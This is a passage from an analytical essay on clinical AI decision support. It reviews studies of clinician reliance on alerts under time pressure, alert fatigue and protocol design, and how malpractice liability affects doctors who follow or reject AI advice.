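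A clinician can sometimes reject a recommendation without reviewing its basis. If the software warns of sepsis in a man who is sitting up, eating breakfast and waiting to be discharged, his condition is good evidence against the warning. Her experience helps her recognize advice that is plainly wrong for the patient, but it helps much less when the advice is plausible.

Whether clinicians can check an urgent tool's output explains how the FDA treats some of its examples. Digoxin, a heart drug, becomes more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. If software flags a low potassium level when a doctor prescribes digoxin and meets the other criteria, the FDA does not treat it as a device. The agency does regulate software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote. Both may concern a patient who needs attention now, but the doctor can quickly verify a potassium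 level.

Elsewhere the FDA's categories are cruder, grouping stroke and sepsis together as examples of life-threatening conditions for which an alarm supports time-critical decisions. Yet on Seymour's figures, spending five minutes checking a sepsis alert would raise the odds of death by about a third of 1%. The doctor's other work is usually what prevents the check, so the lack of time is partly a staffing problem, which a hospital can change but a software developer cannot.

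### Experiments under time pressure

Cummings later helped test directly what people do when time runs short. In Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues' *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, volunteers had five minutes to match missiles to missions, by hand or with an automated planner. In one scenario, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan. Volunteers had twice the odds of using the planner more often in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and their performance did not fall significantly.

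This supports the idea that hurried people rely on automation, but it does not show that they accept its mistakes, because the planner's solutions always met the basic requirements and the volunteers never had a wrong answer to catch. The results come from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Several said afterwards that they should have used the planner when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Time pressure can therefore also make people ignore useful software.

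Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested clinicians under time pressure with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each participant assessed 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image.

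The researchers used the actual output of a working algorithm, including its mistakes. They had trained it on one set of breast cancer images, and it did well on about half the images in the study but made substantial errors on the rest. They counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
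|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgments overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average shift towards the AI's estimate (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of assessments, with or without the countdown. Participants moved closer to the AI's estimates under time pressure, and that difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). Those with more years of experience moved less. When wrong advice misled someone, the resulting estimate was on average eight points further from the truth under time pressure. But each average covers only 19 cases with widely scattered errors, so this gap could easily be chance, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it statistically.

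The 7% figure is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and those in which the participant had been wrong from the start. The error rate must therefore be higher among the assessments in which the AI could have misled someone. On the other hand, some participants may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. A pathologist who estimates 26% one day might estimate 24% two weeks later. The study had no second unaided round to measure this.

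The study's participants had a smaller average error with AI and a ten-second limit than with neither, so the software looks useful for a hospital with too few pathologists to keep up with urgent work. But when the AI disagreed with participants about which side of 25% a sample fell on, its advice corrected 29 wrong judgments and overturned 38 correct ones. Estimates can become more accurate on average while more patients are placed on the wrong side of a threshold.

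Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a ten-second countdown also differs from the pressure of a long list of cases. They cite mixed findings from outside medicine, where people relied on automation more when time was short in one study and less in another.

In *Evaluating the human safety net* (2023), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested how 38 intensive care doctors responded to AI treatment recommendations, some of them unsafe, in a realistic simulated unit with a mannequin as the patient. Most of the doctors promptly rejected the unsafe recommendations, and many asked for a senior colleague. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not go back to the patient's charts and monitors to work out what had gone wrong. A few accepted unsafe advice after a member of the research team, playing a nurse, encouraged them to.

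These doctors kept control by recognising that a treatment was unsafe, without reviewing the basis for the recommendation. This gives some support to Cooley's view of physicians. But a dose that would alarm any specialist is the easiest kind of error to catch. In the pathology study, the wrong estimates looked like ordinary ones, and experienced professionals accepted some of them.

The experiments therefore support the FDA's claim about time better than its claim about bias. People rely more on software when they are rushed, but the best clinical evidence so far does not show that they accept wrong advice more often. They have little chance to check the advice, which is reason enough for someone to test software for urgent decisions before it goes on sale.

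### Stroke alerts and emergency calls

Hospital trials measure whether fast advice leads to fast treatment. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested stroke-flagging software at four Houston-area hospitals, which switched it on one after another in random order. In the 243 patients the researchers analysed, the time from arrival to the start of clot removal fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2).

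If Saver's estimate applies to these patients, saving 11 minutes with one text message would leave about 29 in every 1,000 less disabled. But 11 minutes is far less than the 52 minutes by which the first such product sped up notification in its maker's own evidence. The two figures come from different hospitals, but part of the difference is that a message shortens only the wait for notification. After it arrives, somebody still has to read the scan, assemble a team and move the patient.

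In Houston, the software affected when specialists looked at the scans, but they still looked before operating and decided what to do themselves. The trial did not test whether the alerts also affected how they read the scans, which was the danger the FDA's 2022 letter addressed.

An alert can arrive in time without the person who receives it acting on it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg et al., 2021) reports a trial of software that monitored live emergency calls in Copenhagen. When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, the call was randomly assigned to show the dispatcher an alert or not. Among confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%), a difference that could be due to chance.

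The software could have helped more. By itself it detected 85.0% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working without alerts. The comparison included only arrests the software had already flagged. Dispatchers who saw the alert still missed 22 of these 318 arrests, compared with about 30 expected at the unaided rate for flagged arrests.

Dispatchers had a reason to be sceptical, because fewer than one alert in five concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. But delay can be fatal, and repeating the question about breathing after every alert adds only a few seconds to most calls and may save a life on one. If a dispatcher instead weighs each alert against her own impression of the call, she will dismiss it when her impression is wrong, which is when the alert is most useful.

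### Sepsis and heart disease

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 22 studies with 19,580 emergency patients, sepsis alerts were associated with lower mortality and more complete delivery of the recommended set of treatments (cited in Morosan, Popa and colleagues, 2026, *Barriers to Protocol Adherence in Emergency Departments and Evidence-Based Strategies*). The main uncertainty is whether the alerts caused these improvements.

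A study by Adams and colleagues shows why that is hard to establish. They examined a sepsis alert, used at five US hospitals, that prompts a clinician to confirm each warning. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours were less likely to die than the others. But a clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the ward is quiet, or because the patient has an obvious infection that the clinician was already about to treat. As Taj and colleagues point out, the comparison depends on what clinicians did after the alert, which was not randomly assigned.

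Arabi and colleagues tested a much simpler tool in a large randomised trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024). They introduced electronic sepsis screening in random order on 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, with 60,055 patients in all. After statistical adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower, in relative terms, with the alerts than without them. The alert used three signs that a nurse can check at the bedside in about a minute: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial is good evidence that software for urgent decisions can help patients while still letting its user verify it.

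An alert can also help without naming a disease. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin and colleagues randomised 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram. In one group, it warned the physician if the reading suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the other, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients.

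The benefit was concentrated in patients whose electrocardiogram the software rated as high risk. This is the expected pattern if the warnings caused the benefit, because physicians received warnings only about these patients. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care. The warning gave physicians a reason to examine the patient, but they still had to work out what was wrong.

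RAPIDx AI, an Australian trial, tested software that gave more detailed diagnostic advice. Troponin is a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle, and a high level can mean a heart attack from a ruptured plaque in an artery (type 1) or a less direct injury from sepsis, kidney disease or hard exercise. Emergency doctors who are not cardiology specialists often have to work out the cause. The software gave them probabilities for the different causes, estimated the patient's outlook and recommended treatment.

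Researchers assigned six South Australian emergency departments to use the AI software and six to continue as usual. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024), 26.0% of patients with raised troponin in the AI group died of heart disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with a heart problem within six months, compared with 26.4% in the other group.

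The doctors clearly used the advice. When the software did not classify the illness as a type 1 heart attack, 5.2% of patients had an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, compared with 9.4% under usual care. When it did, 82% received a statin, compared with 68% under usual care. The advice did not appear to lead doctors to send people home wrongly. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) reports that 0.86% of patients discharged straight from the emergency department in the AI group died or had a heart attack within 30 days, compared with 1.1% in the usual-care group.

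A tool that supplied one input to diagnosis nearly halved the use of an invasive test in one group of patients, without measurable harm. The trial is reassuring about the quality of the advice, but it doesn't show whether doctors weighed the recommendations or simply followed them. The lead investigator, Kristina Lambrakis, thinks better outcomes will probably require doctors to adopt the software's findings more widely. She may be right, but the changes doctors made in the trial had no visible effect on the main outcome, so more of the same changes might not either.

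### False alarms and long shifts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving many that turn out not to matter. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it would have raised an alert in 18% of them. About seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of those who did.

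A doctor who examined every flagged patient thoroughly would find nothing seven times out of eight. She would soon examine them less thoroughly, and she would be right to, given her other work. She would still have the formal authority to override each alert, but she would be dismissing alerts as a class, so the one correct alert in eight would get the same few seconds as the others.

To detect fatigue, a hospital has to check whether a clinician overrides correct alerts more often as the number of alerts grows, or towards the end of a shift. Counting all her overrides would not reveal fatigue, since most of the alerts are wrong.

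Doctors can also tire of software they have to open themselves. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a support tool built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The study compared a unit that had the tool with a parallel unit that did not, covering 1,138 patients in total. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours.

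The odds that a physician would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. If that rate held throughout a shift, a doctor who used it for 68% of patients at the start would use it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue and workload. However, physicians may see different patients late in a shift, and the fall in use over the four weeks could also reflect fading novelty.

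The doctors still used the tool for some cases, and the odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. This looks like sensible selection, and SHAKED had not taken control from the doctors, who could stop opening it whenever they liked. But a tired doctor who leaves good advice unread because opening it takes too long has not judged it on its merits. Doctors may be least likely to ask for a second opinion late in a long shift, when they may need it most.

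### How long a check is worth

Whether a doctor should check an urgent alert depends on how often the alert is right, how much harm each minute of delay does, and how much harm a false alarm would do if everyone acted on it. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 stroke alerts, and 700 of the patients have a blocked artery. Suppose also that, as Saver estimated, each minute of delay results in worse disability for 2.6 of every 1,000 patients with a blocked artery.

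The other figures are assumptions. If doctors began the clot-removal procedure on the 300 patients without a blockage, 1% of those patients would suffer serious harm. A specialist who looks at the scan for three minutes catches nine in ten false alarms and never dismisses a real blockage.

| What the hospital does | Worse off because of delay | Harmed by a needless procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
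| Starts the procedure on the alert alone | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Checks for three minutes, then calls the team | 5.5 | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| Calls the team at once and checks while it prepares | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Checking first does more harm than not checking at all, because 700 patients wait three minutes so that 270 can avoid a small risk. The longest check worth making in that order is the one whose delay does as much harm as it prevents:

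longest worthwhile check = (false alarms caught × harm of each) / (true alerts × harm per minute)

In this example, the longest justified check is (270 × 0.01)/(700 × 0.0026), or about one and a half minutes. If only 300 of the 1,000 alerts were right, it would be about eight minutes. A riskier treatment would also justify a longer check.

The totals are rough because a somewhat worse disability and a catheter injury are not equally bad. No competent team would operate without looking at the images, because the surgeon needs them to find the clot. A specialist may also occasionally dismiss a real blockage, which would count against every check. But the last row does not depend much on these details, because if preparing the room and moving the patient take longer than three minutes, the specialist's check does not delay the operation.

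In that row, false alarms still make the team get ready 300 times for patients who do not need it, often in the middle of the night. If the team became so used to false alarms that it took an extra minute to respond to each alert, about 1.8 of the 700 patients with a blockage would be worse off. This alert fatigue would do more harm than the needless procedures that the specialist fails to prevent.

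### Making the decision in advance

A hospital has to decide the order of events in that table beforehand, in a protocol, because a doctor cannot work it out while a patient is losing brain tissue. Morosan and colleagues distinguish a guideline, which gives recommendations for defined circumstances, from a protocol, which turns them into a more prescriptive sequence of actions for local use.

A group of neurologists, radiologists, emergency doctors and nurses could spend several weeks on the questions about stroke software that nobody can answer in three minutes. They could run the software on last year's scans and count what it missed. They could decide that an alert is enough to summon the team and clear the room, because those steps are easy to reverse. The procedure itself could injure the patient, so nobody would start it until a specialist had opened the full images.

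They can also specify what happens when no alert comes. If the protocol says that a doctor who suspects a stroke calls the specialist immediately, whatever the software shows, her call isn't delayed when the software misses a blockage. This keeps the notification parallel, because the software adds a faster route to the specialist and leaves the old one open.

The alert threshold is part of the same decision. The formula for treatment thresholds applies here too, with the benefit of an early alert replacing the benefit of treatment, and the harm of a false alarm, including the attention it uses up, replacing the harm of treatment. The threshold could be a few per cent for a cardiac arrest, where an alert means the dispatcher asks one more question. It should be much higher for a sepsis warning that takes a nurse away from other patients for ten minutes. A company that sets one threshold for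 every hospital makes this judgment for all of them without knowing how many nurses each has on at night.

A doctor who follows a protocol for using the software that a group of clinicians wrote in advance has less discretion during an emergency, but more of what happens reflects clinicians' considered judgment. Writing the protocol resembles the pilot's duty, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control, to check before take-off what the automatic systems will allow. The group can also consult former patients, because patients can seldom discuss the software during their own emergency.

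The group has control only if it finds out what happens after an alert, changes the rules when they work badly, and has colleagues who follow the rules. Morosan and colleagues cite a review in which adherence to protocols in emergency departments ranged from 0% to 98%. They also cite a study of 618 hospitals in 62 countries in which only 19% of sepsis patients received everything recommended for the first three hours. Staff who lack the time to check an alert may also lack the time to carry out the protocol.

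Some departures from a protocol are mistakes, but others are the reason for having a doctor present. If a patient with a flagged scan has advanced cancer and told his doctor last week that he wants no more operations, the doctor should be able to stop the team with one call.

### What happens without an override

When clinicians ignore alerts, frustrated hospitals sometimes turn to a hard stop, a software setting that blocks an order until the clinician changes it or meets a condition. Strom and colleagues tested one in a trial of 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia (*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, 2010). The alert concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding.

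When a clinician in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the software blocked the order and left only narrow ways around it. The block worked as intended, and clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

But two patients who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin had to wait for treatment, and the researchers stopped the trial early. These four delays, among 194 blocked orders, affected patients for whom the usual rule was wrong, the patients an override exists to protect. The trial's measure of success did not capture the delays because it counted an abandoned order as a good result whether or not the patient needed the drug.

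The software was a simple rule with no machine learning, and neither drug is usually needed within minutes. In a faster-moving illness, the same block could harm the patient before anyone reached the pharmacy. A clinician facing a hard stop may understand why the software is wrong and still be unable to act on that knowledge. She then loses effective control and, while the block lasts, much of her formal authority.

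A hospital can interrupt a dangerous habit with less delay to treatment. The software could ask for a reason and then release the order, while a pharmacist receives the same alert and calls the prescriber if the reason looks poor. For an emergency drug, the software could release the order first and ask afterwards. The pharmacist then checks the order while treatment goes ahead, as the specialist does in the stroke example, so the patient does not have to wait for the check.

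## How the prospect of blame changes the decision

A doctor can override software that has no hard stop, but if her patient then comes to harm, she may have to defend the override in court. Her freedom to override the tool therefore depends partly on how she expects judges and juries to treat her.

### Negligence and the four cases

A patient who sues over a diagnosis usually claims negligence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that, in both the United States and Germany, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A doctor breaches this duty if her work falls below the standard of care, which traditionally means the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Some US courts now ask instead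 what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances. Under either version, a doctor can be wrong without being negligent. For example, a radiologist who misses a faint tumour has met the standard if most competent radiologists would have missed it too.

When a hospital uses AI, the software's output becomes one of the circumstances of the doctor's decision. The doctor can follow or reject the output, which may turn out to be right or wrong.

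| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | The patient usually benefits and has nothing to sue over | The patient may come to harm, and the court asks whether a reasonable doctor would have followed the advice |
| The doctor rejects it | The patient may come to harm, and the court asks whether a reasonable doctor would have rejected the advice | The patient usually avoids a mistake and has nothing to sue over |

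A malpractice claim requires an injury, so courts seldom hear about good decisions. A doctor who dismisses nine false alarms from the software gets no legal credit for doing so, but if she also dismisses a tenth that was correct, the patient's lawyer can ask her about it. The lawyer may easily find out about that alarm, because some hospitals permanently store the software's findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

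In the United States, a jury of laypeople usually decides whether the doctor was negligent, after hearing expert witnesses hired by each side. German courts rely heavily on an independent expert they appoint. Many more claims settle than reach a jury, but both sides negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors would treat a radiologist who rejected correct advice. According to 2 Minute Medicine, they asked 1,334 US adults to judge two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died.

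Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the radiologist had used software that either found the abnormality or, like the radiologist, missed it. Some participants also learned how often the software was wrong.

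*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the software had found an abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. In both cases, participants sided with the patient less often when the software had missed it too. Bernstein warns that a radiologist who misses something the software found could be worse off than one who misses it without AI.

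Some extra blame is reasonable, because a correct flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again and suggests that the abnormality was visible. But the strength of that reason depends on how often such flags are wrong, and fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the software's error rate. The rate they need is the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong (100% minus the positive predictive value). That rate was about seven in eight for the sepsis program that Wong and colleagues tested in Michigan. A jury that hears only about a patient who did have sepsis would not know that the doctor had good reason to doubt the alert.

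Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's workflow would change the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The software correctly flagged bleeding on the brain scan, but the radiologist saw none. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make bleeding much worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

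Half the participants considered a case in which the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the software's result. The other half considered a version in which the radiologist read it twice, first without the software and then with it. In the single-reading version, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-reading version. The single-reading figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier study, which, according to Penn State, used the same case.

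The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants were judging how the radiologist had reached the conclusion, as they would have to under negligence law. The result is also encouraging for effective control, because it suggests that jurors may judge a doctor more favorably if she forms her own view first. However, the double-reading radiologist looked twice, the first time without help, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the second look from that of the unaided first one.

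Real jurors also hear lawyers and experts argue for both sides, then deliberate. An expert witness could explain the false discovery rate to them or persuade them that nobody should ignore a flag. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict verdicts. They are still good evidence that ordinary people count it against a doctor if he or she dismissed a flag that was correct.

### When the advice is about treatment

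An earlier experiment also covered doctors who followed wrong advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked US adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one. The patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

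Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the experts that German courts appoint.

| What the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023–24 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
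| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, US adults rated each dose, standard or nonstandard, 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Participants were more forgiving of a doctor who followed the AI's wrong advice than of one who rejected its correct advice.

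By 2023–24, the AI's support raised US adults' ratings of a doctor's decision by only 0.42 points. Public attitudes may have changed, but the two groups of participants may also have differed in other ways. German physicians were the most lenient overall, and they gave a doctor who followed the AI about the same rating for either dose.

Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI for personalised treatment and may even encourage it. That is good for a hospital that wants its doctors to use a well-tested tool, but less welcome if the aim is independent judgment, because the encouragement is the same whether or not the advice suits the patient. The legal incentive matters most to a doctor who is unsure about the advice. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the advice would cause harm should still reject it, since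 avoiding the harm also avoids the lawsuit.

When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the doctor had more freedom to accept or reject the advice. In the later study, doctors who accepted that advice and doctors who rejected it received statistically equivalent ratings in all three groups. Rejecting the AI's advice counted most against the doctor when the advice agreed with standard care, and a doctor who departs from standard care would need a good reason even without AI.

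### Why a doubtful flag leads to more tests

The doctor in the chemotherapy case had to choose between two doses, but a radiologist who doubts an AI flag can order another test. Bernstein fears that radiologists will practise defensive medicine, ordering scans mainly to protect themselves, which would raise costs and make patients anxious.

A small change to the threshold model shows how this could happen. Let B be the benefit to a patient with the disease if a test finds it, and C the harm and cost of the test to any patient. Let L be the weight the doctor gives to the blame she would face for missing the disease. She will order the test when the probability of disease is above

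testing threshold = C / (B + L)

If the doctor considers only the patient, L is zero. Suppose B is 100 and C is 4, so the test is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 4%. A patient with a 1% chance of disease gets a flag with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability to 2.9%, so she should not order the test. But if she thinks that missing a flagged disease could ruin her, she may set L at 100, which lowers her threshold to 2% and leads her to order the test.

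For 1,000 such patients, the tests would find the disease in about 29. The total benefit would be about 2,900 and the total cost 4,000, so the patients as a group would be worse off. The flag affected her decision by raising the probability of disease, as it should, and by raising the penalty for being wrong. The second effect would occur even if the flag had a likelihood ratio of 1 and so carried no information.

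This doctor judged the flag correctly, so she does not have automation bias. She acted against her judgment because she could be blamed for following it. She still has the formal authority to dismiss the flag, but the threat of blame has weakened her effective control.

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of being sued as a source of stress. Doctors may also doubt the software's flags. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists, only two said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. If radiologists like these order more scans after a flag, they are probably not doing so because they trust the software.

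It is less certain that doctors do order more scans, because the mock-jury studies measured what jurors think, not what doctors do. The prospect of blame could also lead to less testing. Participants blamed a radiologist less when the software had made the same mistake, so a doctor may feel safe skipping a test when the software finds nothing. In the Australian heart-attack trial, doctors ordered fewer invasive examinations for patients whom the software did not classify as having a type 1 heart attack. That may have been good medicine, but a doctor who was still worried about one of those patients would have had less legal reason to order the examination.

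### Blame for what others control

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (2025), a white paper led from the University of York by Lawton, Porter and Habli, argues that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", drawing liability away from the companies that built the software and the managers who chose it. The companies decide what data to train the software on and where to set its alert threshold. The clinician controls none of this, but she makes the final decision, and a court can examine that decision far more easily than the inside of a model.

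Lawton and colleagues base their recommendations on simulated consultations in which British diabetes doctors and obstetricians used mock AI tools while treating actors. The clinicians agreed that they would be liable for any harm. One said that "you can't blame a tool for the decision you make". Several doubted themselves when they disagreed with the software, and one felt some pressure to start a patient on insulin. By contrast, 54% of 929 doctors in an Alan Turing Institute survey said they would be confident to ignore AI advice they disagreed with. Doctors may find it harder to act on that confidence in front of a patient than to report it in a survey.

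Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors made a similar argument in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. They wrote that assistive AI could place "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" (quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). Doctors have to catch the software's errors without ignoring its good advice. According to Bettelheim, the article also noted that people consistently hold doctors more liable than the software's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulator, because they see doctors as controlling the technology's use.

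That perception relies on the argument that clinicians keep control. If its premises don't hold in a particular hospital, the doctor there has less control than a jury will assume, and calling the product "support" makes that assumption seem natural.

### What courts have decided

There is very little case law on medical AI. Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases because there were too few real ones, and experts told Bettelheim that radiology has few established precedents. The best-known US decision concerns a simpler kind of software and does not settle who is liable.

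In 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Alabama because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran a set of tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film itself while Sampson was alive. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of a heart condition he had been born with.

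His widow sued the company, the clinic and its two doctors. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court ruled for HeartWise on negligence. The licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the doctors were responsible for interpreting the tests. This looks like an example of the liability sink, because a sentence about formal authority in a contract between two businesses helped protect the software company from a claim by a patient's family.

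But the court had other reasons besides the licence. The widow had not claimed that the company entered data wrongly or that its rules for sorting results were inaccurate, and her own cardiology expert said he was criticising the clinic, not HeartWise. He testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it for a man of 29. The court left open whether a developer with faulty software could be negligent.

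The judges also let the widow's fraud claims against HeartWise go ahead. A company brochure had promised a "comprehensive screening" of heart problems, and the judges found enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's statements. They revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds, without deciding whether anyone had been negligent. The decision therefore gives little guidance to a doctor who studies an AI flag, disagrees with it and turns out to be wrong.

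### The case for keeping the doctor responsible

Patients have good reasons to want one person to be accountable for a diagnosis. An injured patient knows who her doctor was, but she may not know which company trained the model, which one built it into the hospital's records system, or who set the alert threshold. If each can blame the others, she may spend years in court and recover no damages. The doctor is also often the last person who can prevent the harm, and has one less reason to look for errors if someone else will always be held accountable for them.

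Lawton and colleagues accept part of this. They propose "clinician responsibility plus", in which clinicians would remain liable but share that liability with the companies that design and supply the software. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility when AI led to harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

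The argument about protecting patients is good, but it does not require the doctor to bear the whole cost. The law could let a patient claim full damages from the hospital, which could then recover a share from the developer. The argument about attention is weaker. Liability can make a doctor more careful only about things she can notice, and even physicians trained to use AI miss many of its errors. Mock jurors also penalised doctors for disagreeing with the software, so fear of blame gives a doctor a reason to agree with it as well as to check it. The double-reading experiment suggests that careful work can reduce the blame a doctor receives, provided the jury learns how she worked.

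### Shields, developers and written reasons

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. As Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, the AMA also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA says both that organisation and the product's developer should be held responsible for its harmful errors.

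The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when the doctor could not have known about the problem. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation that rests on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the doctor may have no way to verify what the software used. Holding her liable in such a case would not make any patient safer.

But such a shield could make doctors less free to disagree with the software, because it would reduce the legal risk of following advice but probably not the risk of rejecting it. A doctor who followed wrong advice would be protected because the product contributed to the injury. A doctor who rejected correct advice could not claim that the product had injured anyone, so she would probably remain exposed to liability. A legislature could avoid this by extending the protection to doctors who had a sound reason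 for rejecting the advice. It would also have to define use "as intended", because a doctor who used the product for another purpose might lose the protection, and labels that call a product an aid or an adjunct rule out very few uses.

Making developers liable puts pressure on the people who can correct the software for every patient at once. Lawton and colleagues argue that Britain needs new legislation for this, because its product liability law dates from the 1980s and is hard to apply to AI. The European Union revised its rules in 2024, but the revision does not apply in Britain. Contracts can remove the pressure on developers. If a hospital has agreed to cover a vendor's legal losses, the hospital pays even when a court blames the vendor. A framework that the AMA published in October 2026 targets these indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be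 liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

A drawback of developer liability is that it would tend to increase false alarms. Patients sue over missed diseases far more readily than over false alarms, so a developer that fears lawsuits will tend to lower its alert threshold. Doctors would then receive more doubtful flags, and would have to follow up each one or be ready to defend dismissing it. Requiring developers to publish the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, would partly offset this burden, since a doctor's lawyer could show it to the jury. A doctor who uses a general-purpose chatbot may have no such figure to show.

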